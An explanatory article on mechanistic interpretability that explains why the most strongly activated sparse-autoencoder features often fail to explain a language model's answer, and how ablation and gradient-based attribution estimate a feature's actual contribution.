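# Which features drive a language model's answer, and which merely respond to the prompt

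## What is a feature, and when does it drive an answer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal activity produces its output. Researchers who apply it to language models often split that activity into features, each of which tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a city, a turn of phrase or a bug in code. A single prompt token can activate hundreds of features. Only some of them affect the model's answer, and how strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to whether it does.

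### From prompt to answer

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for the next place in the text. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the total. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

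Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one logit means little by itself, and researchers look at the difference between two. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, used the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and subtracted the logit of "happy" from that of "sad". If this logit difference were 2, "sad" would be about seven times as probable as "happy". The token whose logit is subtracted, here "happy", is the baseline token, and choosing a good one is a separate problem.

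Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the other part, a small network called an MLP, transforms what is present at each token separately. After ℓ layers the vector at a token is

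h_ℓ = h₀ + (the sum of everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h₀ represents the token itself. At the end of the stack a last matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into logits.

Because the vector is built by addition, researchers can treat it as a sum of separate contributions and study each one separately. Addition also means, as Elhage and colleagues point out, that information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, so it can be present even if no later layer uses it to produce the answer.

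### The sparse autoencoder

Individual numbers in the residual stream are poor units of analysis, and so are individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its vector has dimensions by giving each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. If it is roughly right, researchers should look for directions, and the usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

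An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the activity at one place in the model, often the residual stream after a particular layer. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature from the internal vector h:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The number zᵢ is the activation of feature i at that token, and the feature "fires" when zᵢ is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the activations:

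h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + ε

Each dᵢ is the decoder direction of a feature, b is a constant vector, and the error ε is what the sum does not reproduce. Training jointly minimizes the squared size of the error and the total of the activations zᵢ. Penalizing the activations keeps most of them at zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. More recent SAEs change the encoder, for instance by giving each feature its own threshold or by keeping only the k largest activations, but still only a small fraction of features are active at a time. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which uses current SAEs for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, reports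 hundreds of active features out of ten thousand to a hundred thousand. It also notes that manipulating features cannot change the error term, the part of the activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the size of the error limits what any feature analysis can establish.

An SAE's list of features is only one possible description of the model. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. A feature can also fail to fire where one would expect it to. In their example, a feature for words starting with S does not fire on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction.

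The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues include an effect on behaviour in their definition, so a direction with no causal relevance to a concept would not count as a feature of it. In most work with SAEs, the word means one of the dᵢ with its activation. Standard training rewards an SAE for rebuilding h from few parts without considering the model's answers, so we have to test whether a given feature affects any answer.

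### How features get their names

An SAE produces numbered directions without labels. To name a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and look for what the passages that activate the feature most strongly have in common. For each feature they discussed, Templeton and colleagues showed a few examples from the 20 passages that activated it most. When there are millions of features, another language model usually reads the passages and writes the description.

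The best-known case is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations per feature on a scale from 0, where the label is irrelevant to the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies it. Strong activations matched the labels well and weak ones less so. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the study, objects that the median text where the bridge feature fires gets a 0 on this scale. By the critic's estimate, made by eye from a published graph, the label fits fewer than 10% of the activations. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That may well be true of one feature at different strengths, but it does not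 follow that the stronger of two different features has the larger effect.

Even a label that fits every activation would describe only the encoder's side of the feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) distinguishes the encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires, from the decoder direction, which determines what the feature then adds to the residual stream. A label made from activating texts therefore gives no information about what would change if the feature were suppressed.

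The text that activates a feature can differ greatly from the text the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but promotes the concept of war when researchers amplify it. The two are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but the effect would be hard to guess from the sentences that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description.

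Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how common the gap is by amplifying features in Google's Gemma 2 2B and collecting the text the model then wrote. A judge model, given only a feature's label, had to pick out that feature's text from three sets. For residual-stream features, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels made from activating texts and 56% with labels made from the tokens that the decoder direction promotes, compared with 33% for guessing. The team also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features and found that they were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13. In the rest, one label generalised or complemented the other. All of these labels had already passed tests of accuracy, so the mismatch may be worse among features in general.

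### What it means to drive an answer

A feature drives an answer on a given prompt if changing the feature's activation would change the model's preference for that answer, measured by the logit difference. A feature that fires on something in the prompt but has little effect on the answer is prompt-associated.

The definition is causal and deliberately narrow. It applies to one prompt and one pair of candidate tokens, and it depends on the reference value, the value to which we imagine changing the activation (often zero). Some features shift the logit difference a lot and many shift it slightly, so separating driving features from prompt-associated ones requires choosing a threshold. A driving feature can also push against the answer, in which case removing it would make the model favour the answer more.

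On the "John feels" prompt, the two features with the largest effect on the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were one for needing or wanting to be alone and one for sadness. A feature for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" was also among the most active, but it presumably responds to the prompt's wording and might have little to do with John's mood.

### Ablation, steering and the gradient

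Researchers have three basic ways to find out what a feature does to an answer. Two of them intervene on the model, and Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, write both as the same update to the internal vector:

h′ = h + (τ − zᵢ)dᵢ

τ is the feature's target activation. The update moves the vector along the feature's direction by the amount needed to reach τ, and the later layers then run on h′ instead of h.

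Ablation sets τ to a reference value, usually zero, which means subtracting zᵢdᵢ. In an invented example, the sadness feature has an activation of 3 and the model prefers "sad" to "happy" by 2.5. Subtracting three times the decoder direction and rerunning the remaining layers lowers the preference to 1.0, so the feature's effect on this prompt is 1.5. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) subtracts from the original vector in this way, which leaves the error term in place. Swapping in the SAE's reconstruction would discard the error along with the feature. Ablation is the most direct test of the definition above, but its results need careful interpretation when other parts of the model can compensate for the loss.

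Two features of similar size can be active at the same token and have very different effects on a particular output. Liu and Deng tested this by ablation. They paired each feature whose decoder direction points towards a coherent group of tokens with another feature of matched size, active at the same position, whose direction shows no such pattern. Across the layers they tested in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing the first kind typically moved the logit of its associated token by 0.8 to 7.1, while removing the second kind moved that logit by 0.02 to 0.13. The test covered only one output token per pair, so the weaker features may have mattered for other outputs.

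Steering changes an activation, often pushing it far beyond its normal range, to see what the model then writes. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also studied a feature that fires on programming errors in several languages, and used steering to test separately whether it influenced the model's behaviour. With the feature turned up, the model predicted an error message for code that had no bug. Such experiments show what a feature can do, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary answers, because the feature may be inactive or much less active on the prompts that produce them.

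The gradient is the slope of the logit difference, meaning how fast the difference would rise or fall if each number in h changed by a tiny amount. Computing it requires no intervention, and it gives the slope along any decoder direction. If the slope along the sadness direction is 0.4, raising that feature's activation from 3 to 3.1 should raise the preference for "sad" by about 0.04. Extending the same slope down to zero activation predicts an effect of 1.2, whereas the imaginary ablation gave 1.5. The gradient takes less compute than ablation because a single backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all features, while ablation needs a new run for every feature at every position.

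### Active, readable, used

Much confusion comes from conflating three claims about a concept and a model. The weakest is that a feature for the concept is active. The second is that one can read the information from the model's activity. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the model's internal vector. The third claim, that the model uses the information for its answer, needs a different kind of evidence.

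A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's own computation. It may just memorise which words go with which label, so researchers also train it on random labels as a check. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which reviews this history, adds that even a sound probe does not show that the model relies on the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers remove the direction the probe found and measure whether the model's performance changes.

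Sometimes a feature is readable but has little effect on the model's answer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models represent relations between a concept and its broader category. In two Llama models, the relation was readable, and the directions that carried it also influenced which words the models predicted. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often about as readable, but changing the directions had only a weak effect on the predictions.

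The same gap appears with SAE features. Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave two Gemma 3 models multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and tested whether feature activations predict wrong answers. The activations were moderately predictive. Given one question that the model got wrong and one that it got right, a classifier using the activations at the end of the prompt would rank the first as more likely to be an error about 72% of the time. The team then selected promising features and changed them one at a time, at the tokens of the question or of the answer options. Of the trials that began with a wrong answer, 0.19% ended with the right one, compared with 0.06% for randomly chosen active features.

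Nourbakhsh and colleagues explain how a feature can predict an error without contributing to it. The feature may fire more often on questions the model gets wrong, perhaps because it tracks uncertainty or topic, while its decoder direction doesn't push the model toward either the right answer or the wrong one. The models were small (1 and 4 billion parameters), and editing single features would miss an error that many features produce together. Editing the selected features shifted the preference between answers slightly more than editing random ones, by 0.19 against 0.15 on average, so some of them had a real but small effect, although the answers almost never changed.

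## Why do the most active features often fail to explain the answer?

Templeton and colleagues originated the comparison between activation and effect. On two prompts, they ranked the active features by activation, by the effect of ablating them, and by attribution, which uses gradients to estimate that effect. The ablation and attribution rankings mostly agreed. The activation ranking differed from both, and on one of the prompts it placed several of the most important features far down the list.

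### Two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Both case studies used the SAE with about a million features at the model's middle layer. The team calculated each feature's attribution by multiplying its activation by the slope of the logit difference along its decoder direction. Attribution takes little compute, so they often used it to choose which features to ablate, but on these two prompts they ablated every active feature.

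On the first prompt, about John, the same two features rank highest by attribution and by ablation. One represents wanting to be alone and is active from the word "alone" onwards. The other represents sadness and is active on "John feels", after the quotation. Templeton and colleagues infer that the model has partly predicted John's mood by the middle layer, and that later layers still process what he said.

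The team ranked features by their average activation over the prompt. Several near the top fire strongly on the start-of-sequence token, which marks the beginning of the text. Without those, the feature for wanting to be alone ranks first, so this ranking does find one of the two. The feature for "be" and one for the word "alone" come next. Both match the quotation, but they do little to explain why the model prefers "sad" to "happy".

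The second prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", takes more steps. The model has to work out where Bryant played, which state that is in, and what the state's capital is. The answer is Sacramento, and the baseline token was Albany, the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Attribution gave the same five in a slightly different order. The prompt doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so those three features represent things the model had to infer.

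The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th, and the Los Angeles feature, which fires on local area codes among other things, 162nd. Someone reading the list from most to least active would pass 69 other features before reaching any of these.

Three of the ten most active features on this prompt were among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. Over the two prompts, ablation effects correlated with attribution at about 0.81 and with activation at about 0.12. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line prediction from attribution would account for about two thirds of the variation in ablation effects, while one from activation would account for between 1% and 2%.

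Three out of ten is still better than chance, since at least 162 features were active and ten picked at random would on average include fewer than one of the top ten. Activation must carry some information about effect, because a feature with zero activation adds nothing to the residual stream, so ablating it changes nothing. But attribution is activation multiplied by a slope, so its much higher correlation with effect must come from the slope, which reflects how the rest of the model responds to the feature.

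Two prompts are limited evidence. Each supplied many features to correlate, but those features were active in the same short text and bore on the same question, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Templeton and colleagues also call the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". On some other prompts, ablation and attribution mainly found features for the words of the prompt or for the output itself, without interesting steps in between. The team suspects that most of the relevant computation in those cases happened before or after the middle layer. Because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment. The exact figures could easily differ elsewhere, but there are good reasons to expect a similar gap in other models.

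### Reading and writing

The calculation of a feature's activation does not use later layers or the two tokens whose logits the researcher compares. If the baseline token were Boston instead of Albany, every activation on the Bryant prompt would stay the same, but every effect could change. So activation cannot in general determine effect. It cannot even show whether a feature pushes towards an answer or against it, because features can do either and activations are never negative. Collecting more prompts does not generally solve the problem, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show for a broad class of cases.

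Suppose one feature has an activation of 8, and the logit difference has a slope of 0.01 along its decoder direction. Removing the feature should lower the logit difference by about 0.08. Removing a second feature, with an activation of only 1 but a slope of 0.5, should lower it by about 0.5, roughly six times as much. Ranking the two features by activation would put the one with the smaller effect first.

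The slope depends on everything between the feature and the output. In the simplest case, the decoder direction points towards some tokens in the unembedding and raises their logits directly. Liu and Deng found that in Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had a decoder direction that favoured a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. Encoder weights that matched a coherent group of input tokens were very common at the start and negligible after the first third of the model. Features in this model therefore tend to recognise words in early layers and predict them in late ones. The split did not appear in Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens.

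A feature can also act through attention. Its decoder direction may change which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to it, without promoting any particular word. Liu and Deng point out that examining the tokens that activate the feature, or the tokens it promotes, would not reveal this role.

Some directions in the residual stream have very little direct effect on any output token. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found that much of the residual stream vector's length comes from a part that barely affects the unembedding's output. An SAE has to reproduce this part too. In layer 25, near the end of the model, only 0.4% of features were substantially aligned with this part, but they made up 40% of the frequently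 firing features.

Some of these features do affect the output. Ablating one pair changed how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Freezing the normalisation step, which rescales the vector before the unembedding, removed most of this change. Such a feature mainly multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can enlarge or shrink a logit difference but is unlikely to reverse it.

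The effect of a given decoder direction can also depend on the rest of the text. In a middle layer of the same model, the team found a pair of features that seemed to track "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one passage, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Steering towards one of the pair shifted the model's continuation towards whatever that feature had been tracking in that passage. A judge model then tried to match each continuation to one of the two features. It was undecided in 4% of cases when it saw examples from the same passage, and in 71% when the examples came from elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes the term "pointer-like" for a feature whose function stays the same while the information involved changes. Even when a feature's meaning is stable, its effect depends on the question. The California feature was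 very important when the question was about the state capital, but had little effect when it was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team.

### Features that fire whatever the question

The start-of-sequence features near the top of the list for the John prompt probably have little to do with John. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the cause in seven open Llama and Qwen models by placing each token in the models' vocabularies at the start of the text. In every model, more than 98% of tokens produced extreme values in the middle layers when they came first, but rarely did so later in a text.

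The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every prompt. This moves the token's vector towards a particular direction, which an early MLP amplifies until a few of the vector's values are often orders of magnitude larger than usual. These values persist until one of the last layers cancels them. Every layer in between normalises the vector before using it. The huge values dominate the normalised vector, so it is almost the same whatever the first token was and contains hardly any information about the question.

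An SAE still has to rebuild these enormous vectors, which requires large activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found 62 features in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B that jointly rebuild the spike and fire almost exclusively on the first token. Only 3% of them reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random starting point, so most are artifacts of a particular training run. Ignoring the first token works well in this model, reducing the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B the share remains at 99.7%, presumably because other tokens produce spikes too, as full stops and line breaks are known to do.

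Ranking features by ablation can be misleading for the same features. Across the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, these features made up about 1% of those in use but caused 2 to 66 times that share of the total damage from ablation. Each one adds some unwanted material alongside its part of the spike, and these additions normally cancel out. Removing one feature leaves the others' additions uncancelled, which accounted for most of the damage in the four models where the team examined the cause. Damage here is measured by the model's loss on ordinary text, so it may not affect the choice between two state capitals, but the result shows that a large ablation effect can have an uninteresting cause.

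Features for single words are a milder case. The vector at each token starts out as a representation of that token, so the encoder can easily match it. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports many features that fire on exact copies of the last few tokens of a text. Templeton and colleagues also noticed that the top features on a prompt often concern syntax, punctuation or specific words. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature is for the bridge itself, but the second most active is for the word "bridge" in several languages.

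Word features are useful to the model, which could hardly infer that John wants solitude without reading "alone". But by the middle layer, earlier layers may already have made that inference and activated the more abstract feature. The word feature could still be active simply because no layer has deleted the information. Ablating it at the middle layer would then change little, even though the word was essential.

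Sun, Stolfo and colleagues describe other features whose activity depends on how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. These features help predict where a full stop should go, but there is no obvious reason for them to favour Sacramento over Albany.

Researchers have ways to move such features down the list. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) multiplies each activation by log(1/f), where f is the fraction of tokens on which the feature normally fires, so a feature that fires on every token scores zero. *Predictive Prompt Analysis* (2025) finds the features for a particular kind of Python code by comparing a request for that kind with an otherwise identical request that leaves it out. This helps to exclude generic features for "write" or "python code". Both corrections make the list more relevant to the subject of the prompt, but neither measures how much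 a feature affects the answer. The feature for "alone" would probably stay high on the list after either correction, since the word is fairly rare and a comparison prompt about John would leave it out.

### Tokens that the answer does not draw on

The model calculates the logits for the next token from the vector at the last position. A feature at an earlier token can affect them only if attention in later layers carries information from that token to the last position, directly or through other tokens. Otherwise, ablating the feature at that earlier token doesn't change the logits, however strongly it fires.

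*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced attention knockout, a test of which tokens matter in this way. It sets the attention between two positions to zero over a few layers and measures how much worse the model's prediction becomes. The prompts stated a subject and a relation. In a question about a country's capital, for example, the country is the subject and "capital of" is the relation. Critical information from tokens outside the subject reached the last position first, and critical information from the subject arrived in later layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test with prompts in English and other languages, and found that blocking the subject and relation tokens hurt the answer mainly in layers 10 to 20.

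These experiments block whole positions, so they do not identify individual features, but they suggest that a feature's layer matters as well as its position. A feature that first appears on the subject after layer 20 would probably come too late to affect the answer, even if it fires strongly and its label fits.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, too, the effects of ablating a feature were concentrated on some of the tokens where it was active. A feature can therefore drive the answer at one token and have little effect at the next. An average over the whole prompt hides this and favours features that stay active over a long stretch of text. It puts the sadness feature at a disadvantage because that feature fires on "John feels", a small part of the prompt, even though the model is about to name a feeling there.

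### Activations on different scales

The activations of two features are comparable only if they are in the same units, which is not always the case. An SAE could double the length of a feature's decoder direction and halve its activation without changing what the feature adds to the residual stream. Delisle and Tan remove this ambiguity by keeping every decoder direction at length 1, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation by the length of the feature's decoder direction. Either way, the activation equals the size of the vector that the feature adds. The rankings for Claude 3 Sonnet already used activations scaled this way, so mismatched units cannot explain why activation did so badly there.

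Even with that correction, features can have very different normal ranges. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) recorded each feature's highest activation over 17.5 million tokens. These maxima varied so widely that a fixed threshold might exclude one feature and count another as active almost all the time. The study therefore counts a feature as active when its activation is at least 20% of its own maximum. *ADAPT* (2026) adds that in Gemma 2 2B the maxima are typically much higher in later layers, so ranking features from several layers together by activation would tend to put those from later layers first.

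Dividing a feature's activation by its maximum measures how unusual that activation is for the feature. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 and a maximum of 50, while another has an activation of 1.8 and a maximum of 2. The first ranks higher by raw activation, but the second ranks higher after dividing, at 90% against 20%. Dividing doesn't change the model's computation, and neither ranking accounts for how later layers respond.

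### Weakly active, heavily used

The California feature is only weakly active on the Bryant prompt but has a large effect on the answer. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly after a mention of California. The prompt never mentions the state, so the model has to infer it from Bryant and the team. The resulting signal may be weaker than one from a word in the prompt, particularly if it is spread over several related features, such as those for the city and the Lakers. But later layers can be very sensitive to a small amount of this signal, because the state determines whether the answer is Sacramento or Albany. This explanation is only plausible, since Templeton and colleagues did not test why the activation was low.

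The SAE may be partly responsible. The activation penalty that keeps most features at zero also makes the SAE underestimate how active the remaining features are, a known problem called shrinkage. The missing part of the signal ends up in the error term, so ablating the feature does not remove it. A feature affected by shrinkage would look less active and less influential than it is.

Discarding weak activations before looking for driving features is risky, because a cut-off that hardly changes the internal vector could still remove an intermediate result the answer depends on. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations not to mean much, and observe that rounding them down to zero can make features more specific without substantially increasing the reconstruction error. Such rounding may be reasonable when the aim is to name features rather than explain an answer.

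## How does a gradient estimate a feature's contribution?

On the two Claude 3 Sonnet prompts, attribution predicted the effect of ablation far better than activation did. Attribution relies on the fact that a smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. If we know how steeply the model's preference for an answer changes with a feature's activation, we can use that slope to estimate what the preference would be without the feature.

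### Deriving the score

Let M be the output measure, for example the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany". Let h be the internal vector at one token, in the layer where the SAE operates. If the vectors at the other tokens in that layer stay as they are, M depends only on h. The gradient g is a list of numbers as long as h, and each entry is the slope of M with respect to the matching entry of h. When h changes by a small vector Δ, M changes by approximately the dot product of Δ and g:

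Δ · g = Δ₁g₁ + Δ₂g₂ + Δ₃g₃ + …

The SAE describes h as a sum, in which a feature with activation z and decoder direction d contributes the vector zd. Removing the feature changes h by −zd, so

M(h − zd) ≈ M(h) − z(d · g)

and therefore

M(h) − M(h − zd) ≈ z(d · g).

The left side is the effect of ablation, meaning the model's preference with the feature minus its preference without it. The right side is the feature's attribution.

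Suppose h has only three entries, with d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and g = (0.5, −2, 0.25). The dot product is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × (−2) + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the feature's activation is 4, its attribution is 2. M is most sensitive to the second entry of h, but the feature adds nothing to that entry, so this sensitivity doesn't affect the feature's attribution.

The estimate would be exact if M changed linearly from h to h − zd. Otherwise the true effect is z(d · g) − ½z²c, where c is the curvature of M along d at some point between the two. The estimate leaves out the second term, called the remainder. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived the same kind of score for image networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They dropped the remainder largely because it would take a lot of computation. In the invented sadness example, attribution predicted an effect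 of 1.2 and ablation gave 1.5, so the remainder is 0.3. For a given curvature, halving the activation would cut the remainder to a quarter. Some methods use more computation to reduce the error. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the slope over several points between h and h − zd.

### Why the score needs both factors

The activation z is the amount of the feature that there is to remove. The slope d · g is the change in M per unit of activation. Three invented features show how the two combine:

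| Feature | Activation z | Slope d · g | Attribution z(d · g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Feature A is by far the most active, but it contributes least to the answer. Removing it should lower the logit difference by 0.4, which would make the answer about 1.5 times less probable relative to the baseline token. Removing B, which has less than a fifth of A's activation, should make the answer about six times less probable by the same measure.

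C has a negative score because its decoder direction lowers M, so removing C should strengthen the model's preference for the answer by 1.5. A researcher looking for driving features would therefore sort by the absolute value of the score and use the sign to tell which features support the answer and which oppose it. The signs would all reverse if M were the baseline's logit minus the answer's.

The slope alone would also be a poor measure of a feature's contribution. Every feature has a decoder direction, so we can calculate a slope for every feature, including the great majority that are inactive. Suppose a fourth feature has a slope of 3 but an activation of zero. The model's preference would respond strongly if this feature fired, but the feature contributes nothing on this prompt, and its attribution is zero. A list sorted by slope could easily be mostly inactive features.

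Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) gives a real example in which one factor is large and the other is small. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each head's weights determine how much it takes from each earlier token. Nanda multiplied these weights by their gradients on a single prompt. Many heads attended substantially to irrelevant tokens, but the gradients there were low, so the products were small and the important connections became visible.

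All features at one token share the same g, so their slopes differ only because their decoder directions differ. A feature whose direction points the same way as g has a large positive slope, and one whose direction is at right angles to g has a slope of zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost at right angles. This is one reason to expect a small slope for a feature unrelated to the choice between the two answers, even if it fires strongly.

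The gradient g differs from token to token. It is close to zero at tokens from which later layers carry almost no information to the end of the prompt, so attribution accounts for a token's position without a separate test such as attention knockout.

The product also removes the problem of units, because it depends only on the vector zd, not on how an SAE splits that vector's length between z and d.

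The attribution of a group of features in the same layer is the sum of their individual attributions, since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. But Nanda warns against adding scores for components in different layers. The earlier component's score already includes any effect it has through the later one, so the sum would count that effect twice. Even within a layer, where the estimates add up, the true effect of removing two features together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

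### The calculation in practice

For a single prompt and a reference value of zero, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the internal vector at every token in the chosen layer. The SAE's encoder turns each vector into activations.
2. Calculate M from the logits at the last token.
3. Run a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from M back through the layers and produces the gradient g at every token.
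4. For each active feature at each token, multiply its activation by d · g.

Training also uses backward passes, to find how the output depends on the model's weights and then adjust them. Here the weights stay fixed, and the gradient measures how the output depends on the model's internal activity on one prompt.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so scoring every active feature at every token takes roughly the compute of three forward passes. The dot products add little. Ablating the features one at a time on a prompt of 15 tokens, with 200 active features per token, takes 3,000 forward passes, about a thousand times the compute of attribution. Rerunning only the layers after the SAE saves some of this, but the number of runs still grows with the length of the prompt and the number of prompts averaged over.

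The gap is larger for larger models and longer texts. Nanda estimated that testing all 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL separately at each of 100 tokens would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute as attribution with a second prompt. Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because one could first test each head at all positions together and then examine only the important ones more closely. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each combination would need its own run.

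Researchers often use attribution to decide what to ablate, as they did with Claude 3 Sonnet. Kramár and colleagues recommend measuring each component's effect directly, starting with the largest absolute score and working down the list. This step, which they call verification, removes components that scored high but have little effect. It misses a feature that drives the answer but whose score is wrongly close to zero, because the researcher never gets that far down the list. For this reason, Nanda regards missed components as the more serious error and recommends using attribution to generate hypotheses to test by other means.

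Researchers also have to choose how to combine scores from different tokens and prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep token positions separate when all the prompts follow a template in which each position always has the same role. For other text, they add up a feature's scores over all tokens before averaging over prompts. If a feature promotes the answer on one prompt and suppresses it on another, a plain average can be near zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of the score for each pair of prompts before averaging, but this discards the sign of the feature's effect.

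### Splicing in the SAE

Deep-learning software can calculate gradients automatically, but only for quantities used to compute the output. On an ordinary run, the SAE computes features from h, but the model computes its output from h without using those features, so the software can't calculate a gradient for them.

One solution is to calculate g on this ordinary run, then take its dot product with each feature's decoder direction d. By the chain rule, d · g is exactly the slope of M with respect to that feature's activation. Templeton and colleagues define their scores this way.

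The other method is to splice the SAE into the model. At the chosen layer, Marks and colleagues replace h with the SAE's reconstruction plus the error ε. This sum equals h exactly, so the model's output doesn't change. But the SAE's activations are now part of the calculation, so the backward pass produces a gradient for each of them.

The error must be held constant when the gradient is computed, or every feature gets a gradient of zero. Suppose h is the single number 10 and the reconstruction is 9, so the error is 1. If a feature's activation rises slightly, the reconstruction might become 9.1. If the software then recalculates the error as h minus the reconstruction, the error falls to 0.9. The sum of the reconstruction and the error is still 10, so changing the feature appears to have no effect. Marks and colleagues solve this with a stop gradient, an instruction to treat the error as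 a constant during the backward pass. With the error fixed at 1, the sum rises to 10.1 and the feature's gradient is correct.

The stop gradient interferes with computing scores for earlier layers. With the error held constant, the gradient can reach those layers only through the SAE's encoder, which distorts it. The team therefore copies the gradient from the spliced vector directly to the original one, bypassing the SAE. Earlier layers then receive the gradient they would have had without the splice.

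Elimadi (2026) uses a more compact version in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. It adds the reconstruction to h and subtracts a copy that the backward pass treats as a constant. The two cancel, so h keeps its value, but gradients still reach the features through the added reconstruction. For the features of a single SAE, this gives the same slopes as taking d · g directly. The full splice takes more work but is useful when many layers have SAEs. Marks and colleagues use the full splice to estimate how features affect each other as well as the output.

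The error also gets a score, ε · g, which estimates how much M would fall if the part of h that the SAE missed were removed. A large score would mean the list of features leaves out something important. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the errors accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's activity, but removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

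Some methods leave out the SAE's reconstruction error. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each activation by its gradient, but passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers. It assumes the reconstruction is lossless, which is rarely true. When it isn't, the gradient describes a slightly different model, one that runs on the reconstruction. The scores may still be useful, but if using the reconstruction changes the model's answer, they measure each feature's contribution to the new answer.

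### A reference value from a second prompt

So far we have imagined removing a feature completely. To estimate the effect of changing its activation from z to some other reference value z′, we replace z in the formula with the difference:

attribution = (z − z′)(d · g)

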